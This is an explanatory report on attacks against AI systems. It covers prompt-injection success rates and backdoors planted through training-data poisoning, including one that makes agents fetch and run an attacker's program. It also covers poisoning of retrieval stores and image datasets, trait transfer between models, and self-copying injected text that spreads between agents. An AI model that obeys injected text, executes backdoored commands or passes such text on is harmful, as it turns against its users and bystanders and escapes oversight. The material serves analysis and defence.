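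*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that alter a model's task without replacing it, which is closer to biasing its advice. The attacks succeeded 11.1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2 percent on DeepSeek V3.1. A defence built into the prompt lowered these rates only to 8.1 and 22.1 percent. An enemy can plant hundreds of documents, so even a success rate of one in ten could be useful.

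### How well do models resist in 2026?

Published success rates range from 0 to 99 percent, because the tests differ in the attacker's skill, the number of tries allowed and the safeguards in place. The security company Gray Swan runs the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. Gray Swan works with government institutes in Britain and the United States, but AI developers also help to design and pay for the competition, and their employees are among the paper's co-authors. The competition is therefore more independent than a developer's own test, but not fully independent.

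Anthropic compared its Claude Opus 5 with competitors' models on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. Anthropic also reported its own browser test, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Google's models alongside three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *INFUSE* (2026) is a research benchmark that covers several model families.

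| Source | Who measured | What counts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Gray Swan and partners | Each attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 0.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% |
| Schneier on Security | Anthropic, on Gray Swan's benchmark | Any success in 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| The Decoder | Anthropic | 129 browser scenarios | Claude Opus 5 0% |
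| Kurakin and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Any success in 320 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon 34%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 90%, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 99% each |
| *INFUSE* | Academic benchmark | Each attack run, averaged over models | 19.6% |

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, covers an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. With an independent 4.7 percent chance on every attempt, the figures would be 38 percent within ten (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99 percent within a hundred. Attacks evidently keep failing in some scenarios however often the attacker tries.

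The attacker's skill matters at least as much. Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of 16 agents that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. When weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts. When Argon itself ran the swarm, the defending Argon resisted 87 percent of attacks within 150 attempts and 66 percent within 320. A model's measured resistance can therefore become out of date as attackers improve, even if the model has not changed.

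These are harsh conditions. The team turned off Google's defences outside the model, and the swarm saw the result of every attempt. Its goal was also a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so the model could not resist the attack just by recognising something dangerous. In a smaller test with Google's defences on, a swarm run by GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. VentureBeat reports that safeguards also cut the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding tasks from 7.03 to 2.09 percent per attempt.

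The near-total failure of the open-weight models matters because an attacker who knows that an opponent's system runs on one of them can download the same model and rehearse as often as it likes, without sending the real system anything. A defender who wants to mislead a hacking agent can do the same. The real system's instructions and tools would still differ from those in the rehearsal, which lowers the odds of success.

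Developers can reduce the harm without making the model itself more resistant. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes filters that look for injected text before the model reads it. Dziemian and colleagues favour designs that limit what an agent may do and keep outside text from steering its actions. For example, software could require human approval before an agent that has read a stranger's e-mail sends anything. Because such rules block actions, they do little for a decision-support system that only gives advice.

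## How can training data be corrupted before a system is used?

Data poisoning can last longer than an attack that places a document in a language model's inputs, which biases the model's advice only while the document is there. A document in the training data may alter the model's parameters, and the change remains after the document is gone. The attacker poisons the data before the deployer uses the system, and sometimes before the deployer has chosen one.

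### How a model learns an error

Training treats the labels in a model's examples as correct. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" therefore pushes the model towards classifying cats as dogs. One such picture rarely matters, because thousands of correctly labelled ones push the other way.

A rough calculation shows when they fail to. Suppose n clean examples link a word to the right answer, p poisoned examples link it to the attacker's answer, and the model simply reproduces the proportions in its data. It then gives the attacker's answer with probability:

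p / (n + p)

If a model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data, 250 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones on the same subject would make it give the attacker's answer 2.4 percent of the time. If the attacker picked a string that no clean example contained, the model would give that answer to the string 100 percent of the time, whether the rest of the dataset held a million documents or a billion. Real models are more complicated, because they may learn nothing from a handful of examples and they generalise from related words. But the calculation suggests why the amount of clean data on the same subject can matter more than the size of the whole dataset.

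### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, for example by mislabelling examples at random. They compete with all the clean data, so they need a lot of poison. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, put the usual requirement for image classifiers at more than 20 percent of the training set. For language models, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words a model finds equally plausible and is lower in better models:

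Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and the two P's are the perplexities of a poisoned and a clean model on clean text. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 22 gives Δ = 0.1. The damage follows an approximate power law, so each tenfold cut in ε divides the damage by about the same factor.

A targeted error affects only the cases the attacker chose. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) shows that poisoned training data can make a language model misclassify security alerts, which would help an intruder. The model otherwise works, but its developer may notice the error because it appears on ordinary inputs.

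A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger. A developer who does not know the trigger will probably never include it in a test, so will measure normal accuracy.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examines how much poisoned data a backdoor requires. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double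 the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The trigger contained "sudo", a computer command for running tasks with elevated rights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this harmless effect partly because they could measure it without further training.

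They gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the replies, counting a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Their share of the largest model's training data was:

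420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, trained on its usual 12 billion tokens, the share was more than 20 times larger, at 0.0035 percent, but the attack worked about equally well. This fits the rough calculation above, since clean documents almost never contain the exact trigger.

The team found the same pattern with two other backdoors. The first made an existing model switch from English to German. The second made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

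The researchers put the 250 documents directly into the training data, so the study did not show that anyone could get them into a real developer's data. It also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data. Anthropic limited the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, but ExecutiveGov reported that it held for a model "of any size".

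### Harmful backdoors need more

In October 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers tested a harmful backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own computer would supply.

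When 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5 percent of prompts with the rare string. On a single try, the rates were 50.9 and 1.8 percent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake record of a software change, worked far better than imitation conversations. This makes filtering harder because ordinary prose has fewer features that a filter can detect.

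The attack succeeded much less often with less poison. The table shows how often the rare string worked at least once in 32 tries after all the training. The last row shows the average of three runs, and every other row shows a single run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
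| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger also failed with 250 documents at all three sizes. The comparison with the earlier gibberish study is inexact because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held an eighth as much text. But 2,500 documents held slightly more text than that study used, and they barely worked. A harmful backdoor that survives later training seems to need much more poisoned data than one that produces gibberish. The results for 50,000 documents are too erratic to show whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters more here.

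Poisoning that shifts a model's opinion fades more than a backdoor does. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, it moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their backdoor. Neither team tested why the results differed.

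### From a planted item to a deployed model

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, and most planted text never gets through the developer's pipeline. Graf and colleagues measured the losses for comments under web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through published tools. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Rules on matters such as length and repetition then passed 28.8 percent of the pages, a language filter 40.4 percent of the remainder, and a quality filter 47.1 percent of what was left:

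0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. But an attacker can skip pages without comments, and on the rest each comment has about a 4 percent chance of getting in, so roughly 6,300 published comments would be enough. Moderators would delete some. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the gibberish study, so 250 of them might have no effect. Filters could help more if they judged comments separately, because current filters judge the whole page, and a good article can help a planted comment get through.

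Some image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than pictures, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put different pictures there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures, at about $60. A developer can block this by keeping a digital fingerprint of each picture and rejecting any that has changed.

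Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples, many of them from contractors or crowds of paid workers. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but researchers have studied this route less. Filters may miss poisoned examples once they are in the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. Most set-ups found none of the poison, which looked like ordinary examples on the right subject. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the poison a filter finds with how many of the examples it flags are actually poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results for collections of images and text. It looks for patterns shared by a group of examples, and it suppressed diverse attacks across 19 configurations. However, it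 also removes harmless data from clean collections, and attacks designed to evade it remain a problem.

Many deployers download a base model or an adapter, which is a small file that changes how a base model behaves. The publisher may have deliberately poisoned the download, and deployers cannot filter training data they never see. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples to acquire a backdoor than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and still scored 96.6 to 98.3 percent on clean inputs.

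The deployer can test the finished model instead. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes programs that search for a small pattern that pushes many inputs to the same answer. It also describes checks for inputs whose answer stays the same however much noise is added. Developers can also remove neurons that stay idle on clean inputs, then fine-tune the model. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes training a model to neutralise triggers that its developer does not know. For agents, Hu and colleagues favour screening each command before it runs, which works whatever the trigger is.

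A retrieval store is a collection of documents that a system searches before it answers. An attacker can poison it with little effort and without changing the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack in which five planted documents per question made the system give the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. The operator can delete the documents once someone finds them, whereas removing poison from a trained model may require retraining it.

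### Nightshade

Artists already use poisoning against companies that train image generators on their work without permission. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Nightshade for this purpose. It makes small changes to a picture so that it looks the same to people but resembles another subject to a model. If developers ignore an artist's request not to copy the work and train on it, a picture of a car, for example, teaches the model to draw cows.

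Nightshade relies on each subject being scarce in the training data. In a popular collection of 600 million captioned pictures, only 0.1 percent, or 600,000, had captions mentioning "dog". A few dozen poisoned pictures could not outnumber those, but they all change the model in the same direction. Ordinary pictures of a subject vary so much that their effects partly cancel. Developers also update finished models on newer, smaller collections, which probably helps the attacker too.

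Corrupting one subject with simple mislabelling took 500 to 1,000 pictures. With Nightshade, 50 pictures were enough to make it highly likely that Stable Diffusion SDXL, then a leading open image generator, would draw cows when asked for cars. The damage spread to related subjects, so poison aimed at "fantasy art" also affected "dragon". After about 250 attacks on different subjects, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything.

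People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024, according to VentureBeat. The download count does not measure how many poisoned pictures reached a training set, and VentureBeat reported no damage to a commercial model. Developers can also counter the poisoning. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a program that estimates the perturbation in a picture and subtracts it. Experts told Scientific American that tools like Nightshade are not a long-term solution for artists.

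### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Sadeghi, who led an audit of chatbots for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, cites figures from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that put the network at 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year. The project's researchers called the practice "LLM grooming" in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but described influencing chatbots only as a "potential intent".

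The network has influenced what some chatbots retrieve. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. Of the 416 answers that four chatbots gave to 13 repeated questions in April 2025, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Its researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past safeguards.

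Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions about claims that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce, and see little evidence of grooming. But both explanations can be true, because a network that publishes millions of articles will cover subjects that nobody else writes about, and may do so on purpose. In either case, a chatbot that cites a page has found it by searching, so the citation does not show that the page was in its training data. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports the same kind of evidence from July 2026. Some coverage blurs the distinction between searching and training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in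 its headline but quotes a NewsGuard statement about "retrieved data".

The evidence about training is weaker. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later count is at most 0.002 percent of the roughly 2 billion pages in one monthly release. It is far more than 250 documents, but Pravda's claims about Ukraine compete with a great deal of other reporting, unlike a trigger that appears nowhere else. Its claims would face less competition on obscure subjects and in smaller languages.

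The lab could not test whether these pages had changed a model, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. It did get the model to complete, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. This is good evidence that the model was trained on the text, but not that it would endorse the claim if asked. The lab found no trace in the model of nearly 10,000 archived pages from a site belonging to another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger. Most articles from the Chinese network Glassbridge never entered the archive, because the pages loaded their text with a script that the crawler does not run.

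### Does poisoning suit a state?

A state can poison training data years before a conflict, and the model may then carry the backdoor into a closed network that the state could not otherwise reach. If the trigger is a file path or phrase that the victim already uses, nobody has to deliver it. Published figures for the resources needed are low, at $60 for pictures or a few thousand web comments. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon already gives its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Such models learn partly from public text, so the United States could be exposed to this kind of attack.

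It is less clear that poisoning is hard to attribute. An anonymous comment reveals little about its writer, but Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, had published an analysis of the Pravda network by February 2024. According to Riddle Russia, Viginum also documented that links to the network's sites had been inserted into Wikipedia articles. A campaign to change opinions has to publish a lot of material, which attracts investigators. A small backdoor is easier to hide, but the one that worked with 250 documents only made models produce gibberish.

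The attacker also has to guess how the target's developer collects and filters data. Doppelgänger and Glassbridge may have failed for reasons unrelated to their content. Systems that armies train on their own sensor recordings learn little or nothing from the web, so an attacker would need access to a contractor or a database. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* argues that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets because they use narrower data and fewer checks. The argument is plausible but applies only to attackers who can reach that data.

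Poisoned web data is hard to limit to one target, because any developer can collect the same pages, including those who build civilian systems and those in the attacker's own country. Proposals for the United States to poison its rivals' data face the same problem. The attacker also does not control when a developer trains its next model or when an army replaces the old one.

An attacker can check whether a backdoor works in a public chatbot by typing the trigger and reading the reply, but this risks leaving the trigger in the operator's records. The attacker has no way to check a closed military system. Even if the public version of a model responds to the trigger, further training for the military version may have weakened the backdoor, or software around the model may block the command.

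## Why do the effects reach systems that were not the target?

Spillover, meaning effects on systems or people the attacker did not aim at, can happen because models share a weakness, were trained on the same data, or read the same planted text. A model can also pass traits to models trained on its output, and some planted text leads an AI agent to copy it to other agents. An attacker who poisons web data cannot check whether the poison works in a closed military system, and cannot easily find out which other systems have absorbed it.

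### Models with the same weakness

Inputs built against one model often fool others, largely because models learn similar features from similar data. If two organisations use the same model, an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other, unless the organisations have set them up very differently.

Military and civilian AI tools may share weaknesses. A former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools of military and intelligence analysts are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. That is one person's impression, and it doesn't show how much the military versions differ. But if it is roughly right, a reliable way to mislead the military tool would often work on the civilian product too.

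Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks of networks of AI systems. Sharing a model need not raise the average number of failures, but it makes them happen together. Suppose 20 hospitals each use an AI model, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding an input that defeats any given model. On average, one hospital's model fails, whether or not the hospitals share a model. If they use 20 unrelated models, the chance that five or more fail is about 1 in 400. If they all use the same model, there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 fail.

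A shared weakness harms a bystander only if somebody delivers the crafted input to the bystander's system. A pattern on a truck never reaches a hospital's software, so shared weaknesses matter most when other people copy the method. Attacks also transfer unreliably between unrelated systems. For example, the program that beat KataGo won few games against other Go programs. When organisations share a model, its supplier can protect all of them with one fix.

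### Shared data and shared base models

Poisoned data can reach systems the attacker did not target because developers collect it themselves. INSS (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes how this happens when developers do ordinary work such as scraping public datasets, reusing open-source material and downloading other people's models. Users of the finished system may never see the original manipulation, only its effects on a search result or a recommendation.

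An attack can damage a bystander's model more than the target's. Suppose an attacker targets a large company by putting 10 million words of poison in a collection that a university also trains on. The company trains on 10 trillion words in total and the university on 100 billion, so the poison makes up 0.0001 percent of the company's data and 0.01 percent of the university's, a share 100 times larger. When the aim is to make a model worse at everything, damage grows with the share, so the university's model is harmed more. For a simple backdoor, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, so both models could acquire it.

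Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, compares data poisoning in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) with older kinds of sabotage, such as contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol, which has few consequences for civilians. White argues that corrupting modern datasets can affect civilian infrastructure and humanitarian work that the saboteur never considered, because these datasets are mixed, reused and shared between civilian and military users. White gives no example of this happening.

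Homeland Security Newswire's essay *The Data Is the Target* makes a similar point about war. Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so armies have a reason to combine their own sensor readings and intercepted messages with commercial and public information. That makes civilian data worth attacking. For example, an attacker who wanted to mislead a navy might falsify data in a commercial ship-tracking service that insurers and ports also use. The essay concludes that someone trying only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses and harm civilians.

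The essay illustrates the danger of mixed data with an incident in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. According to Hindustan Times, an analyst's chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The report does not suggest that anyone had tampered with the data, so this is not a case of poisoning. It is still good evidence that a wrong answer drawn from mixed sources can look convincing enough to put military aircraft in the air.

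Developers are known to share data, but there is little evidence that poison aimed at one system has damaged another. The best experimental evidence is that Hu and colleagues' harmful backdoor survived clean training, so organisations that build different products on the same poisoned base model could all inherit it. But the backdoor needed a lot of poison, and developers filter and retrain in different ways, so poison that survives in one model may disappear from another.

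### Signs, web pages and documents

Many systems other than the target may read a planted text. Suppose 10,000 agents read a web page containing an injected instruction, only one of them belongs to the target, and each has a 2 percent chance of following the instruction. The attacker has a 2 percent chance of misleading the target and can expect to mislead about 200 bystanders.

Other AI systems may well be easier to fool than the target. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others. An attacker who tries hard to get past a well-defended military system may therefore produce text that works better on ordinary assistants than on that system.

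The harm to other systems depends on how specific the text is. An instruction to discount reports from one district does nothing to a shopping assistant, whereas an instruction to delete files could damage any agent with access to files. The attacker can limit this harm by naming details that only the target has, but must know those details first.

Signs and patterns have a shorter reach, because they affect only the cameras that pass them. A printed sign telling an enemy's vehicles to proceed might also mislead a civilian car that uses a similar model. Researchers have shown that signs can redirect driving models, but there is little evidence of effects on unintended vehicles. Patterns endanger bystanders less than readable text does, because they often fail when the camera is at a different distance or the system uses a different detector.

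### Models that learn from other models

Developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), which is cheaper than collecting new data. If the teacher has learned a false claim and repeats it, the student may learn it too. Developers can filter the teacher's output for such claims.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can inherit traits from a teacher model in a way that filters cannot easily catch, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. In one example, the researchers told the teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned the student on those numbers, which never mentioned cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes expressed enthusiasm for cats.

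Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models built on different base models. A simplified calculation suggests why the shared base matters. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and suppose a small change Δ gave the teacher its trait, so that its parameters are now θ₀ + Δ. For a small change, the teacher's output on any input shifts by about JΔ, where J is a table of how fast each number in the output changes with each parameter. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to copy the teacher's output. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, its first step moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η (eta) is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is:

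Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the student never moves against the teacher's change, even if the input was a list of numbers. Normally the student moves at least slightly in the same direction, and it may pick up part of the trait. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

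The calculation gives the direction of the first step but doesn't show whether the trait becomes strong enough to notice. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small open model from Google. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter and leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the results on GPT models. If it does, the risk is lower for developers who retrain all of a model's parameters.

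A trait can spread this way only between models that share a base, which limits its reach. An attacker who corrupted one company's model would not expect the trait to pass this way to a competitor's unrelated model. But many organisations fine-tune the same few open models and publish data generated with them, so their models often share a base. The researchers chose both the teacher and the student in these experiments, so the results do not show that an attack on a real organisation's model would reach anyone else.

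### Text that copies itself

An agent that can send messages or write files can pass on whatever it has read. Some attackers inject text that instructs the agent to copy that text into what it writes. The next agent to read that output may do the same, so the text can spread like a computer worm, without further help from the attacker.

Three Israeli researchers demonstrated this in a laboratory with a worm called Morris II, as Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes. The prompts worked both as text and inside image files, but the researchers did not test them on a publicly available e-mail assistant, and the worm had not appeared in the wild, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. Prompt Infection showed that malicious instructions can pass directly from one language model to another, as *Autonomous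 LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes. In 2024, Agent Smith simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs, and a single doctored picture in one agent's memory led to the infection of almost all of them. The agents all ran the same open model, so the experiment is also an extreme example of a shared weakness.

Later experiments used software that people actually run. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer and connect it to messaging services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. The attacker could send messages in shared channels and publish add-ons, as any outsider can. The team counted an agent as infected if it had saved the planted text in its own settings, acted on it at each restart and sent it on to other agents.

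In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, covering five language models, three ways of delivering the text and three harmful actions, the attack succeeded 63 percent of the time. Malicious add-ons worked best, succeeding in 82 percent of trials and against all five models. The infection spread up to five steps from the first agent, but it weakened when the agents had to write out the text themselves, because the models altered it. A similar attack infected agents built on Hermes Agent, an independently written program, at comparable rates. The weakness therefore probably comes from a design the two programs share, in which the agent loads its saved files as trusted instructions.

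OpenClaw's own sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the team examined had effective protections switched on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a worm that also survives restarts by hiding in saved files and moves between different agent programs without adaptation.

A worm can spread without hidden commands. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied goals and ideas that agents pass on by openly persuading one another. The study used a six-agent coding team and a chain of agents that met briefly and lost their working memory between sessions. Some agents wrote the idea into files they kept, so it survived the loss of memory.

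Xakep, a Russian computer security magazine, reports that 88 percent of attempts to pass on an idea went through the file that describes an agent's personality, and 55 percent of these infected the next agent. Attempts through ordinary working files apparently succeeded about 17 percent of the time. In separate tests, the researchers passed four harmful instructions along a chain of 20 agents, and all four survived. If each step had only a 55 percent chance of success, an instruction would survive 20 steps about once in 156,000 attempts (0.55²⁰). These instructions must have been much more infectious than average, or the researchers must have retried failed steps. Some instructions changed along the way and were better at infecting new agents by the end.

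A one-paragraph warning in the agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers then tried more than 150 variants over 15 rounds to get past the warning on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and none infected more than one agent in the chain. Agents with specific work to do were also less likely to pass ideas on, and harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* (2026).

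Two cases involve commercial products. The security researcher Håkon Måløy showed that Microsoft's Copilot for Word could copy hidden instructions from a source document into the new document it was writing (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). Anyone who then used the new document as a source would spread the instructions further. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found self-copying injections. In simulations, agents copied these injections into their own e-mails and files, but OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). All of these are demonstrations or tests, not confirmed outbreaks among agents in ordinary use.

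### When does copied text keep spreading?

If each newly compromised agent contacts c others, and each of those has a chance p of being compromised, then each case leads on average to R = c × p new ones. One initial case therefore leads to an average of Rⁿ new cases in round n. The table assumes five contacts per agent.

| Chance of succumbing | New cases per case (R) | New cases in the tenth round |
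|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 58 |
| 55% | 2.75 | about 25,000 |

At a 30 percent success rate, one case becomes about 171 in ten rounds, counting the first. At 15 percent, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 cases in total. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore prevent a large outbreak. Spread also depends on how many contacts each agent has. At the 17 percent that Xakep reports for ordinary files, five contacts are too few to keep the spread going (R = 0.85), but six are just enough (R = 1.02).

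Protecting only some of the agents can stop an outbreak. If a share v of agents carry a warning that always works, R falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × (1 − v), and the outbreak dies out once v exceeds one third.

Fading has a similar effect. Suppose R starts at 1.5 but falls by 10% after each round because the models garble the text as they copy it. The number of new cases peaks at about 2.7 in the fourth round and then declines. AgentWorm faded only when the agents rewrote the text, so an attacker can avoid fading by having them pass on a web address instead.

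These calculations assume that agents mix at random and that there are always new ones to infect. In practice, a company's agents mostly contact one another and may all run the same model. An average success rate of 30 percent might mean that three in ten agents run a model that the text always infects. In a company where every agent runs that model, each infected agent would infect five more, while in a company that uses a resistant model the outbreak would not start. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to which bystanders the text would reach.

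### Can an attacker confine the effect?

Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' AI systems to gain a decisive advantage. To avoid harming others, the United States would have to confine the effects to those systems.

The most promising way to confine a backdoor is a narrow trigger, such as the company name in a file path that Hu and colleagues used. But the trigger has to be something only the target uses, and a company's name may also appear in the folders of its suppliers and customers. A rare string would be safer for bystanders, but it worked less well, and the attacker would have to get it into the target's input. An attacker who can't see whether the trigger works has a reason to choose a broader one, which puts more bystanders at risk.

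Any model trained on the poisoned data may carry the backdoor, even if its trigger is narrow. Someone other than the attacker may also discover the trigger.

An attacker may instead try to cause a single error, such as teaching a model that a certain vehicle is harmless. This avoids harming people who use the model for other things, but it may still mislead anyone who asks about that vehicle, including people on the attacker's own side. The error may also spread to related subjects, as the damage from Nightshade did.

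The attacker could also try to make the effect expire. This is easiest with planted text, which the attacker can delete from any site they control. But text that copies itself may already be in other people's files. The attacker could include an instruction to stop after a certain number of copies, but models may alter the instruction as they copy the text. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, some harmful instructions became more infectious as they changed.

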